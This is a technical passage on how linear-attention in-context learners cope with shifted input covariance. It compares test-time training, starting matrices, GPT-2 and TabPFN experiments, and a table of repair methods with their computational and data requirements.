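The layer estimates the task vector as $Au$. After the update, its estimate on the same prompt is $Au$ plus a multiple of $\sum_j (y_j - x_j^\top A u)\,x_j$, which is a gradient step on the $k$ new examples. Test-time training therefore has much the same effect as a second layer, except that the step size can be chosen after the shift. For the layer trained on variances 4 and 1 and tested with the axes swapped, the best step size is about 0.25. With plenty of examples, this step lowers the normalised error from 7.3 to 0.06, while a step of 0.5 would only lower it to 7.2.

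With fewer examples, a badly tuned starting matrix makes the prediction less accurate. Suppose a layer trained on long prompts with identity covariance in 20 dimensions receives inputs twice as large. Its normalised error is 9 before the update. With the best step size, the update reduces this to $9\cdot 21/(k+21)$, which is 3.1 for $k = 40$. Starting from $A = 0$ would give 0.34.

Gozeten and colleagues find a similar advantage for starting from zero when only the task changes. They measure the error on fresh prompts for the same task, with identity covariances and exact labels. For $d = 20$ and $n = 40$, a zero matrix is a better starting point than the pretrained layer once $k$ exceeds about 45. A single task requires only a rank-one matrix, while a full-rank pretrained matrix still passes sampling noise from the prompt into its predictions. The gain from a pretrained start is also small.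 It is proportional to $k/(k+d)$ and lowers the normalised error by at most about 0.04, from an initial 0.34.

The theory assumes that inputs have the same distribution in pretraining and testing. But one theorem allows other starting matrices, provided they don't overshoot, so it also applies to a layer pretrained on inputs with a larger variance than the test inputs. If the test inputs are half as large as in pretraining, with $d = 20$ and $n = k = 40$, the theorem predicts that one step lowers the normalised error from 0.59 to 0.24. It does not cover the more harmful case, where the test inputs are larger than in pretraining.

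With a GPT-2 model, Gozeten and colleagues also reversed which directions had high task variance, keeping the input covariance at the identity. Pretraining again helped when $k$ was small and hurt when it was large. They also tested TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to classify rows of data tables in context. After test-time training, TabPFN with 200 examples in its prompt was nearly as accurate as the original model with 1,000. The shorter prompt reduces computation at prediction time, but the method doesn't reduce the need for labelled data, since the training itself used 1,000 examples. Real tables may well have different input covariances from the pretraining data, but the experiment did not separate that effect from others.

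### What each repair needs

The correction methods differ in what they require once the input covariance has changed. The last column gives the kind of data used in each method's main experiments. None of these experiments changed the input covariance in a controlled way.

| Repair | Extra computation | Extra examples or knowledge | Main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation as a divisor | Very little | None, but corrects only one scale | Familiar inputs, one variable |
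| Mesa-layer or MesaNet | A least-squares solve for each query | None beyond the prompt | Dynamical systems, language |
| Repeated gradient steps by a gated convolution | One model run per step | A step size that suits the new inputs | Larger task vectors |
| Low-rank adapter | None per prompt after fitting | The new covariance, or labelled prompts to learn it from | New task covariance |
| One step of test-time training | A weight update for each task | Labelled examples to train on, and a suitable step size | New tasks, data tables |

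An adapter requires the least computation when the covariance changes once and then stays the same, because one correction works for every later task. If the covariance can change from one prompt to the next, a built-in solver is more suitable because it computes a new inverse for each prompt and works without advance information about the shift.
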